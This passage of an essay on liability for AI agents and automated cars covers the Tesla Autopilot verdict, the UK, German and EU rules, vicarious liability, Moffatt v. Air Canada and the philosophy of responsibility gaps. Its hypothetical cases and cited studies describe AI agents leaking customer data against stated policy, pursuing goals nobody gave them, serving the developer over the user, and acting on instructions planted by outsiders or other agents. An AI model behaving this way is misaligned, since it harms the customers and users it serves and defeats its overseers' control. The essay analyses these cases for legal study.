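The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other associations support the appeal. Their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) says that the victims faulted the car for lacking three features: software that limits where Autopilot works, a camera that watches the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. None was customary in 2019, and Florida judges a design by what was technically possible when the maker built the product. The last feature could also have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there and cause crashes behind them.

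The point about braking is good, but the argument is much less convincing about the roads where Autopilot works, because the victims' experts said that Cadillac already restricted its own system to suitable roads. The longer lock-out that Moore proposed would also have needed no new hardware.

The Chamber's broader worry is that Tesla might have reduced its liability by selling the car with no driver assistance, and that if other companies draw that lesson, features that save lives may never reach the market. That would be a real loss, but the law's second test compares Autopilot with a reasonable alternative design, which can still include Autopilot. If a version that locked out drivers like McGee for a week would have kept most of the benefit, making Tesla pay for omitting the lockout encourages companies to build the better version. The Chamber's argument is stronger if companies can't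 tell in advance which improvements a jury will demand.

Tesla has a better chance of reducing the punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in another Autopilot case because the features met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury blamed the driver more than the company. Florida also limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, and the parties disagree about which figure to triple. Bloom started from the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. If the appeals court starts from Tesla's $42.57 million, the limit is $127.71 million and the total falls to about $170 million. Without any punitive damages, Tesla would owe $42.57 million, less than the $60 million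 settlement it turned down before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

### The same percentages for an injured driver

Suppose McGee had been the one hurt, with losses of $10 million, and a jury had divided the fault in the same way. California reduces a claim by the claimant's share of fault, however large, so he would receive $3.3 million from Tesla there. Most states, as Marquette University Law School explains, bar claims by people who are mostly at fault, so he would receive nothing in those states. Florida adopted such a rule in 2023 for most negligence claims. Such a rule could not have barred the claims of Benavides and Angulo, because they had done nothing wrong.

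A warning helps a maker most when the claim is over the user's own injury or death. Users who understood a danger and went ahead are likely to bear more of the fault, and if their share passes half, they may lose their whole claim. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, so the typical claim is harder to win than the one in *Benavides*. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that Tesla settled a case in September over a 2023 crash that killed a driver, so no jury decided how to divide the fault.

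But under Florida's rules, a user's informed acceptance can also reduce what a third party receives, even though the third party accepted nothing. If Tesla had persuaded the jury that McGee was 90% responsible, its part of the compensation would have fallen from $42.57 million to $12.9 million, although the victims' conduct and losses would have been the same. The victims would have had to get the difference from McGee, a private individual.

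### When the user no longer has to watch

Tesla's main defence was that McGee had a duty to watch the road. Some countries have begun to make rules for cars good enough that nobody has to. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene. While the car is driving itself, a person sitting where they could take control is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way it drives. If the car asks them to take over, this protection ends once the time allowed for doing so has passed. They remain responsible for matters other than the driving, such as insurance.

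The Act requires each authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle behaves and can be fined. Under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured people, including the person in the driving seat, and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, such as the maker. The insurer owes the person in the driving seat nothing if the accident was entirely due to their carelessness in letting the car drive itself when it shouldn't have. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

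Germany has gone less far. Its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, lets drivers turn their attention away from the traffic while a highly automated system is driving, as long as they stay alert enough to take over when the system prompts them or when it is obvious that they must. But they still legally count as drivers, and the vehicle's keeper remains liable for injuries even when not at fault.

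Neither country lets a maker escape responsibility by giving more warnings. In Britain, responsibility moves away from the user when public authorities judge that the car is safe without supervision. That suggests asking developers of AI agents whether they are selling a tool that the user must watch or one that the user can leave alone. A developer that advertises an agent as able to chase invoices while the owner sleeps has little ground to blame the owner for not watching it.

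### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Article 4 defines products to include software. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, this covers AI systems, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

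Injured people must show that the product was defective and caused their damage, but need not prove the maker was careless. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes a machine's user makes through lack of concentration, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If a European court applied these rules to a case like McGee's, his inattention would not by itself excuse the maker.

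Article 13 lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, but a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the maker's liability to that person. Under such a rule, Tesla would have owed Benavides's parents and Angulo all $129 million and would have had to pursue McGee for his share. That seems fairer to the plaintiffs than the Florida result, because the company that chose the design would bear the risk that a careless user can't pay.

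Article 15 prevents makers from limiting or excluding their liability to an injured person by contract, whether that person is a user or a stranger. So if an agent is defective and causes harm that the directive covers, the developer can't rely on a clause in its terms that makes the user responsible for everything the agent does.

However, the directive covers only certain harms to individuals: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves, though other laws may cover them.

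### The repair shop and its developer

That limit means the directive would probably not help anyone in cases A, B or C, because none of the repair shop's three losses involves an injury or damaged property. American product liability also deals mainly with physical harm, so the customers would have to rely on another kind of claim, such as carelessness. But the reasoning about foreseeable misuse does not depend on the type of loss, and a court could use much of it to decide whether the developer was careless.

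In case A, where the substitute part did not fit, the owner is like the injured driver because the loss fell on the person who had read the rule. The best argument against the developer is that the agent could easily have been designed to ask before buying a part whose fit it couldn't confirm. That is a reason to share the loss, but an owner who could have turned the default off may well bear most of it.

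The developer's position is much worse in case B, where the agent wrote to a customer's employer about an overdue invoice. Unlike in the Key Largo crash, nobody misused the product or got distracted. The agent followed a rule that the developer had written for every shop that bought it, and the developer could easily have foreseen that some customers would give a work address. Writing first to the address on the invoice would have taken almost no extra effort. The developer may answer that the owner could have checked the file, and the owner should fairly carry part of the blame for that. But if a court followed Florida's approach and assigned the developer 33% of the fault, the customer could collect only $1,650 of the $5,000 from the developer and would have to get the rest from the shop.

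In case C, the agent published the customer list although its policy said it never would. Tesla's manual said Autosteer was only for highways, but Tesla sold a car that let drivers use it elsewhere. A developer does something similar if it publishes a rule against sharing customer data and relies on training alone to enforce it, when it could have blocked the agent from sending the records out. If the developer has also warned that its models sometimes break their policies, the warning shows that it expected some leaks and chose to sell the agent without the block.

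If the policy was untrue, the owner, who relied on it, could also sue in Florida for negligent misrepresentation, but a customer who had never seen it could not. The customer would have to argue, as Benavides's family did, that the design was careless or defective, and what the owner had agreed to would not defeat that argument.

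## The view that consent is beside the point: vicarious liability

Suppose the owner of the repair shop sends an employee to deliver a part, and the employee runs a red light and hits a cyclist. In the United States the cyclist can claim compensation from the shop because the driver was working for it, without showing that the owner did anything wrong. The shop is liable even if the owner hired a driver with a perfect record and forbade anyone to run red lights.

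If this rule, vicarious liability, also covered AI agents, users would be liable for their agents' wrongs whether or not they had read the published defaults, and informed acceptance would matter much less. The idea is appealing because the shop chose the agent and keeps the money that its invoice reminders bring in, while the customer who lost a contract over one of them had no part in that choice.

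### How an employer becomes liable

The cyclist has to show that the driver was the shop's employee and committed a legal wrong in the course of the shop's work.

Whether someone is an employee depends mainly on control. An employer can tell an employee how to do a job, whereas a customer who hires a removal firm can only say what to move and where. American courts ask whether the person hiring has the right to give such orders, so an owner who has that right but never supervises the driver is still an employer.

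Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for an employee's actions only if those actions were wrongful. If a shop's driver was careful and a cyclist swerved in front of the van, the shop owes nothing.

The employee must also have been doing the employer's work. A driver who speeds to reach a customer on time is doing that work badly, and the shop is liable even if it had banned speeding. A driver who borrows the van on Sunday to move a friend's furniture isn't doing the shop's work, so anyone the driver hurts on that trip generally has no claim of this kind against the shop.

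If the cyclist shows all this, the driver and the shop are both liable, though often only the shop can pay. What the owner knew or accepted makes no difference at any stage.

### Why make an innocent employer pay?

One reason is that whoever takes the profits of an activity should also bear its losses. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the legal scholar Paula Dalley, who argues that the basic principle of agency law is that people who choose to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences. Dalley adds that delegating lets a business do more, which exposes the public to more risk. In the repair shop, for example, an owner who used to write ten reminders a week can now send hundreds.

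Another reason for vicarious liability is deterrence, since an employer who has to pay for employees' wrongs will choose and supervise them more carefully. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, quotes the political theorist Harold Laski, who in 1916 called this "the most valuable check in the conduct of social life". Lior makes the same argument about AI. Victims can do little to protect themselves, and no court can make software pay, so the law has to put pressure on the people behind it.

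Liability without fault also affects how much people use a risky tool. Suppose each reminder saves the owner $3 worth of time, and one in every 1,000 costs a customer $5,000 however careful the owner is. On average, a reminder costs other people $5. If only careless owners have to pay, a careful owner still gains by sending reminders. If the owner has to pay regardless, each reminder costs the owner more than it saves, so the owner will stop or look for a better agent.

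Employers can also spread a loss through insurance or higher prices, while the same loss might ruin a single victim. And outsiders need to know that somebody will answer for what an agent does. Riedl and Desai argue that if people could send out agents, keep the gains and disown the harm, business done through agents would almost vanish because nobody would want to deal with them. American law even lets outsiders rely on appearances, so a company that gives someone an impressive title and a business card may have to honour a contract it never authorised that person to make. A similar rule would make sense for an AI agent that writes from the shop's address in the shop's name.

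These reasons support making somebody behind the agent pay, but not all of them support choosing the user. The owner decides which tasks to hand over and which records to connect, but only the developer can retrain the agent. The developer also profits from the agent, and one with a million customers can absorb a $20,000 loss far more easily than a shop with two employees. Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right, which would often make the developer liable. The need for trust is the best reason for choosing the user, because the customer knows the shop and may never find out whose software it uses.

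### Software is not an employee

The obstacle in American law is that a computer program can't be an employee. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which Kolt quotes, treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

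Treating an AI agent as a tool rather than an employee may make its user harder to hold liable. People who hurt someone with a tool are usually liable only if they were careless or meant to do it. A careful employer may have to pay for harm caused by a careless employee. But a tool can't be careless, so if its user was careful, there may be no wrong for anyone to pay for.

The Institute left room for change by describing this as the position "at present". Kolt notes that it cited a single article in support and none of the earlier scholars who disagreed. Some of those scholars thought agency law suits software well because it already deals with assistants who use their own judgement and sometimes disobey. Others replied that many of its rules concern agents' own duties and liability, which make little sense for a program. Kolt suggests a possible compromise, in which the case for applying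 agency law grows with the software's autonomy.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, offer a reply that doesn't require software to be an employee. They would judge a program's behaviour by outward standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the people who use or build it responsible for the result. The law already judges careless people this way, whether or not they thought they were being careful. A court could then find the missing wrong by asking whether a clerk who sent the same letter would have been careless, without pretending that the program had thoughts.

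Ayres and Balkin also argue that people shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. This is the best argument for the view. If a human clerk carelessly harms a customer, the shop pays even if the owner was careful. If software makes the same mistake and the law treats the software as a tool, the customer has to prove that the owner was careless, so the shop would reduce its liability by replacing the clerk with software.

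But firms have been replacing workers with machines for two centuries, and the law generally hasn't held them liable as if the workers were still there. A building owner who replaced lift operators with push buttons was no longer liable for operators' mistakes, and injured passengers could seek compensation from the lift's maker. Herbosch (2025) similarly argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that existing law needs adjusting rather than replacing. But because product liability deals mainly with physical harm, many people harmed by an agent's letters or leaks would lose their claim against the firm using it without gaining one against its maker.

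Lior goes further than Ayres and Balkin and would make the person behind an AI system liable without fault, as if the system were an employee with no money. Lior admits that the comparison is partly false, because programs aren't servants, and that some people would find it simpler to adopt strict liability directly. Lior answers that judges need familiar comparisons to make sense of new technology. That's true, but a comparison chosen because it produces a certain rule can't also justify that rule.

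Lior does not always hold the user responsible either. Responsibility falls on whoever had the most control in the circumstances. Lior expects this to be the designer or manufacturer while a technology is new, and more often the owner or operator once it is common. If several people qualify, each is liable for the whole loss. If someone hacks an agent, Lior would usually hold the designer, programmer or manufacturer liable, unlike the American banks whose terms make the customer responsible.

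Making the software a legal person would remove the technical obstacle, but an agent without money can't compensate anyone. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that nonhuman legal persons such as companies, Hindu idols and rivers have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay similarly conclude that attributing an AI's conduct to the people it acts for achieves what supporters of legal personhood want without making the AI a person.

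Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, holds the user responsible without relying on employment law. The argument uses Promise Theory, a way of modelling how independent agents cooperate, in which whoever accepts a service is responsible for having accepted it. Burgess concludes that users have the final responsibility for using an agent because they chose to rely on the whole chain of services behind it. This explains why users can't simply blame their suppliers, but it's less helpful when the agent affects strangers. The customer's employer also received the agent's letter and chose how to react, and that hardly makes the employer responsible for sending it.

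### "The AI did it"

Some firms have argued that they should not be held responsible for what their software does because it acts independently. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website after their grandmother died. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page on the site ruled out applying after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought tickets between Vancouver and Toronto, and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

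*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He decided that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages.

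Rivers found the airline itself careless and treated the chatbot as its instrument, much as the Restatement would, so this was not vicarious liability. Air Canada's argument would have been odd even if the chatbot had been an employee, since employers are responsible for what employees tell customers. In an email to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The case also concerned a chatbot that only gave information, not an agent that bought things or sent letters by itself.

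California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect in January 2026. Under this section, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system and faces a claim for harm can't argue that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

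So the statute removes an excuse without making users vicariously liable. Victims still have to show some legal wrong, such as a failure to take the ordinary care that California law already required of everyone. The owner of a Californian repair shop can't defend a leak by saying that the agent decided to publish the records, but can still argue that they took every reasonable precaution and that the developer was to blame. Under vicarious liability, by contrast, an employer can't escape liability for an employee's carelessness by showing that the employer was careful.

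### A client or an employer?

Even if courts treated AI agents as workers, they might not treat them as employees. Under American law, someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs, so a homeowner doesn't have to pay when the plumber's van hits somebody on the way to the job. An owner who tells an agent to chase overdue invoices sets the goal and leaves the methods to the software, which looks more like hiring a collection agency than supervising a clerk.

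Lior disagrees, and applies the factors for identifying an employee in the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958). They include how closely the employer controls the details of the work, how much skill the job requires, how long the work lasts, and whether the two sides think of themselves as employer and employee. Lior thought that AI met most of these tests, but had in mind software built for one narrow purpose. An agent that plans its own steps fits the control and skill factors less well. It still resembles an employee in that it works for the shop every day, in the shop's name, on an ordinary part of the shop's business.

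The objection also has an unwelcome consequence. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who warns that if liability depends on control, operators of AI could avoid it by failing to control their programs. American courts could prevent this by asking what the owner had the right to control, as they do with employees. The owner of the repair shop can change the defaults, disconnect the customer records or switch the agent off, even if they never do.

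A better answer is that the rule about contractors makes sense because a contractor is a separate business. The plumber has money or insurance, sets prices that cover the risk of accidents, and can appear in court. An AI agent has no business of its own, so if courts called it an independent contractor, the injured person could not sue it as they could sue the plumber.

But the developer is a separate business that decides how the agent works, serves many customers and can buy insurance, so it may resemble the collection agency more than the software does. The agent would then be like a worker whom the developer employs and lends to the shop.

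Courts have had to decide who is liable for the acts of borrowed workers. In *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority had hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured a man. The contract treated the driver as the hirer's employee. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, still held the harbour authority liable, because the hirer could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. A court that reasoned this way about an AI agent might hold the developer liable if the agent garbled an address and sent a bill to a stranger. The case against the shop would be stronger if the owner had left on a rule they could have changed.

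The comparison with a human agent is also weaker when an AI agent isn't loyal to its user. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent whose user wants an item for less than $500. It finds the item for $425 but pays $450 to another seller, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would break a duty to the person they worked for. If an agent serves its developer's interests while spending the user's money, it's hard to say it works for the user alone.

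### When knowing makes things worse for the user

People who hire a contractor are still responsible for choosing one carefully. Under the Restatement, people are also liable for their own carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or controlling those who act for them, and Kolt proposes a comparable rule for AI. The harm has to be foreseeable, and Kolt thinks this condition may be too strict for agents that behave unpredictably. But a disclosed policy makes some harms, such as those from a letter to a workplace, very easy to foresee.

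A user's knowledge can also be grounds for liability under other rules. In most American states, under the rule of negligent entrustment, people who lend a car to a driver they know to be drunk are liable for their own carelessness in lending it, even though the driver doesn't work for them. The rule is about handing things to people, so a court would have to extend it to cover software. The reasoning applies more easily, because an owner who gives customer records to an agent known to mishandle them has also given something potentially harmful to a recipient likely to misuse it.

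Under the traditional common-law rule, a dog's keeper is liable, even if not careless, when the dog injures someone through a dangerous tendency the keeper knew about. Many American states have since passed stricter dog-bite laws. A user who has read a developer's warning differs from a keeper whose dog has already bitten someone, because the old rule concerns tendencies that are unusual for the kind of animal, while developers warn that their models in general sometimes depart from the published policy. The comparison would fit better if the user had seen this particular agent leak records before.

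Roughly, American law treats people as reckless if they know of a serious risk, could remove it with little effort and go ahead anyway. In many states, recklessness exposes them to punitive damages. A user who turned the agent on after reading its policies would rarely be reckless, but one who left it on after three customers had complained about letters to their employers might be.

Knowing that a model can be wrong can also create a duty to check its output. Ayres and Balkin give the example of someone who asks a language model to list another person's crimes and then publishes the answer. A reasonable user knows that the model may invent crimes, so they should verify the list first. The duty depends on how reliable the model is, and in 2024 Ayres and Balkin expected that some models might eventually be good enough to rely on.

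If knowledge increases liability, users may prefer not to read the policies. These rules limit that temptation by also counting what people had reason to know, so an owner who ignores a one-page policy gains little. Vicarious liability avoids the problem by making informed and uninformed owners equally liable.

### The repair shop and its imaginary clerk

Vicarious liability protects outsiders, so it doesn't help with the loss in case A, where the agent bought a $460 part that didn't fit and only the shop lost money. The seller is an outsider, though, and would expect the shop to pay. An employer normally has to pay when a clerk orders the wrong part, and contract statutes in states such as Connecticut recognise purchases made by software.

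In case B, the agent was plainly doing the shop's work when it wrote to the customer's employer about an overdue invoice. It's less clear that the letter was a legal wrong. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act restricts letters to third parties, but it mainly covers firms that collect other people's debts. California's debt collection law also covers businesses that regularly collect consumer debts owed to them. The same letter might therefore be illegal in some states but not others. Where it's lawful, the shop wouldn't have to pay even if a clerk had sent it.

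In case C, the agent published the customer list against its stated policy. Relying on that policy doesn't help the owner, because employers are often liable for acts they have forbidden their employees to do. If a clerk's careless leak would have been a legal wrong, the customer could claim the $20,000 from the shop without proving that the owner was careless.

An employer has a better defence if the clerk leaked the list for private reasons. In 2014 an employee of the British supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because the employee was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company and not doing his job. The user of an AI agent would rarely have this defence. Lior points out that an AI agent, unlike a human employee, has no life outside work, so almost everything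 it does while switched on is part of the job. In this respect, a user could be liable for more than an employer is.

That may be less true of newer agents. Gervais and Nay draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies of their own. If an agent published the list while pursuing a goal nobody at the shop had given it, the owner could argue that it was no longer doing the shop's work. A court that accepted this argument would deny the customer a claim against the shop because the agent was out of control, which is when the customer most needs someone to be liable.

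## The view that responsibility is shared, and the worry that nobody has it

Suppose that in case C the repair shop's owner could say the agent published the customer list to pursue a goal nobody had given it, and the developer could say nobody could have predicted this. Then no one would have to answer for the customer's $20,000 loss. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm that someone ought to answer for but that nobody can rightly be held responsible for. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the term comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 work on machines that learn. Other philosophers reply that such gaps are rare, because agents act for people who direct them and can stop them, and those people share the responsibility.

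### A war crime without a culprit

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an armed aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because it mistook its target or misread its orders. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should be tried when the pilot is an artificial intelligence.

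The programmers may have been careful, and they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets. If they gave that warning, Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to whoever sends the system into battle anyway. But his main reason for excusing the programmers is that a system that learns from experience will make choices they neither predicted nor controlled. He compares blaming them with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

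The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft out, much as an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this is enough to make the officer responsible when a weapon is merely unreliable. But the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less the officer's orders determine what it does, and eventually it is unfair to punish the officer. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but understands too little to be responsible. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because either the victims would have nobody to hold to account or an officer would be blamed unfairly.

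Sparrow's remark about the warning describes a simple case of informed acceptance, in which the maker discloses a limitation and the buyer goes ahead. His three-sentence treatment of it seems too quick. A warning doesn't explain why the maker left in a fault it could have fixed, which was the victims' complaint about Tesla. His point about the officer is better, and it also limits what users accept. Someone who accepts that a tool will sometimes miss hasn't obviously accepted whatever an independent decision-maker may choose to do.

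However, Sparrow is asking about punishment. Imprisoning officers for something they couldn't control is much worse than making a business pay for harm done by an agent it profits from, and employers already pay for their employees' wrongs without being thought wicked. So in Case C there could be nobody to blame but still somebody who owes compensation. A gap in responsibility is more likely in criminal law, because serious crimes usually require intent or knowledge. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that an agent may depart from its user's prompt through errors, misalignment or instructions planted by an outsider, and so commit a crime that neither its user nor its developer could have predicted.

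### Acting together

The most influential reply, Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), accepts that a self-driving car acts, in the sense that it pursues goals and follows rules. But other people set those goals, and someone can always stop the car. In his example, a child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting independently. If the parent instead tells the child to rake the leaves and checks the work, they are doing it together, even if the child does most of the raking. If an adult directs a child to rob a bank in the same way, we blame the adult.

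Nyholm thinks unpredictability does not by itself create a responsibility gap, because anyone who knowingly uses a dangerous machine that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does. He thinks a gap would require a machine that acted independently of everybody, such as a military robot that appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere. He grants that people could one day lose control of advanced robots, and that gaps might then appear.

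Two crashes in 2016 illustrate how he decides which people are responsible. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. Nobody was hurt, and Google admitted it bore "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, killing the man in the Tesla. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible".

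Both cars were doing most of the driving, so Nyholm distinguishes the cases by who was supervising. If the person in the car has the job of watching the road and taking over, that person is responsible, like the adult in the robbery. If the company's engineers monitor the car and adjust it until it drives as they think it should, they are the main people responsible, even though the passenger chose the destination.

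The contrast is less clear in practice, because Tesla also promised to improve its cars after the crash. By Nyholm's test, its engineers were therefore supervising too, from a distance. Most developers of AI agents are in the same position, because they can update the agent and its user can switch it off. Nyholm says that in such cases the traveller sets the goal and the company determines how to reach it, but he doesn't try to settle who is more responsible.

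He does suggest asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who broadly understands how it works. In the repair shop case, some answers point to the owner, who can stop the agent and hears from angry customers. Others point to the developer, who understands the agent and wrote the rules it follows.

The owner and developer may never have spoken to each other, so it is odd to call them a team. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, goes further and denies that the machine is a partner, because following someone's instructions under supervision is not enough for acting together. He thinks we should treat an AI system as an instrument, like a police dog. People who train and sell such dogs must train them properly, make sure the handler can control them and explain the risks. Handlers must learn those risks, protect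 bystanders and not use the dog where the danger is too great. Anyone who fails in these duties is responsible for what follows, whether or not the other party failed too.

This account seems to fit the repair shop better, since it doesn't require the owner and the developer to act together. It also shows what is wrong with Sparrow's remark about warnings. Telling the handler about the risks is only one of the seller's duties, and a seller who honestly describes a badly trained dog still fails in another by selling it.

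In case C, Köhler would ask whether the developer gave the owner a reasonable way to keep customer records private, and whether the owner gave the agent more access than its tasks needed. If both had done all anyone could reasonably expect, and the risk had been low, he would call the leak an accident and say there is no responsibility gap, because nobody ought to answer for it. That's plausible as a claim about blame, but the customer would still have lost $20,000, which is one reason to want insurance or a rule like vicarious liability.

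Some gaps in responsibility are practical. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that under current designs, responsibility for agents' actions can't be clearly assigned or enforced, particularly when agents trigger one another's actions. If a supplier's agent sent the message that led the shop's agent to publish the list, someone may well be responsible, but the customer might never find out who. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility of agents with no identifiable owner and suggests finding ways to hold the AI itself accountable. Better records would help trace responsibility in the supplier case, but not when an agent has no owner.

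### Picking from a menu

Clatterbuck and colleagues address the user's choice more directly by asking whose attitude to risk an agent should have. In one of their examples, Nate and Kate both like restaurant A more than twice as much as restaurant B. Each has a 50% chance of getting a table at A and is certain of one at B. If dinner at A is worth 10 to them, dinner at B is worth 4 and no dinner is worth 0, trying A is worth 5 on average. Nate tries A, while Kate books B because she'd rather be sure of a meal. An assistant therefore couldn't choose for them based only on their tastes and the odds.

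A proxy agent copies its user's attitude and acts as the user would. This suits an assistant that writes emails in someone's name. The agent and its user act together, so the user shares the credit and the blame. But a user can reasonably disown an email full of insults that they would never have written.

The developer of an off-the-shelf tool chooses its attitude to risk, and users pick the version they want. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this with retirement funds. In an illustration from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grows to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio, with a worst loss of 14% along the way, and to $892,028 in an aggressive one, with a worst loss of 44.4%. An investor who saw those figures and picked the aggressive portfolio can't complain that it was risky if they lose 40%.

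Users who pick from an informative menu take some responsibility for the risk they face. The developer still has a duty of care, which Clatterbuck and colleagues explain through the British case *Donoghue v Stevenson*. Under this duty, people must take reasonable care not to injure those they can foresee their actions will affect. For a developer, this includes testing how each version behaves. A developer that releases an agent untested is negligent, like a driver who never has the brakes checked, and one that releases an agent knowing it takes wild chances is reckless.

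The developer must also decide which options not to offer. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an investment agent so risk-seeking that it puts all its user's savings into lottery tickets. They think the developer may have reason not to offer it, though they admit that protecting adults from their own choices is controversial. The case for limits is much stronger when other people are in danger, for example from a car that drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit because its passenger hates being late.

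The repair shop's agent mixes the two models. It writes in the shop's name, as a proxy would, but follows rules that its developer wrote for every shop. In case A, it acted as a tool when it bought the substitute part. If the developer had offered a cautious setting that asks before buying a doubtful part and a fast one that doesn't, and the owner had chosen the fast one, then under the menu argument the owner would be responsible for the bad fit as well as the higher price.

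### Choosing for someone who hasn't said

Developers still need a default for owners who never open the settings. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk is unknown, we should assume they are as cautious as anyone can reasonably be. Her example is a driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but doesn't need it to fix the belts and arrive late, even if it turns out that all the passengers would have preferred to go without belts. Under this rule, the agent should ask the owner before it buys a part that may not fit.

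Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak's rule counts the harm of a loss but not of a missed gain. Suppose a $460 substitute has an 80% chance of fitting. If it fits, the shop finishes a job this week and makes $300, and if it doesn't, the shop loses the $460. Buying is worth $148 on average (80% of $300 minus 20% of $460), so if waiting means losing the job, the cautious default leaves owners worse off on average. An owner who would have taken the chance has a real complaint. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that anyone who thinks losses matter more than missed gains is already very cautious, so Buchak's rule builds in the caution it is used to recommend.

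They are right about money, but the seat belt example is convincing because it involves injuries, which money may not make up for. The rule makes more sense for serious or permanent harms than for a wasted $460, especially if an owner can change the default in a few seconds. A sensible developer might therefore let the agent risk money on parts but make it ask before sending customer records anywhere.

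### Does sharing divide responsibility or multiply it?

Compensation has to be divided, because the customer in case C lost $20,000 and shouldn't receive $40,000, but blame doesn't. If two clerks each forget to lock the shop's back door, neither is only half to blame because the other forgot too. *AI and Responsibility* (2025) therefore argues that the problem with AI is an abundance of responsible people, while others see a lack of them.

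*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which participants rated how responsible a user, an AI system and sometimes a developer were for a harm. Adding a developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user, more so when the AI acted more independently, but barely changed those for the AI. People seem to treat responsibility as something that humans split among themselves. Sometimes this is reasonable, since a user whom the developer misled is less to blame. It's harder to see why a user who knew everything should be less to blame because the developer knew it too.

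Blame can fall short of the harm even when many people are responsible. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a definition of responsibility gaps that includes cases where people can be held to account, but none deserves as much blame as the harm seems to call for. For example, a serious leak might result from one engineer's small oversight, a tester's haste and an owner's failure to read a message. *Uncovering the gap* argues that AI's responsibility gaps reduce either to this old problem of many hands or to the question of whether a group can itself be responsible. If so, AI agents make a familiar problem more common rather than creating a new one.

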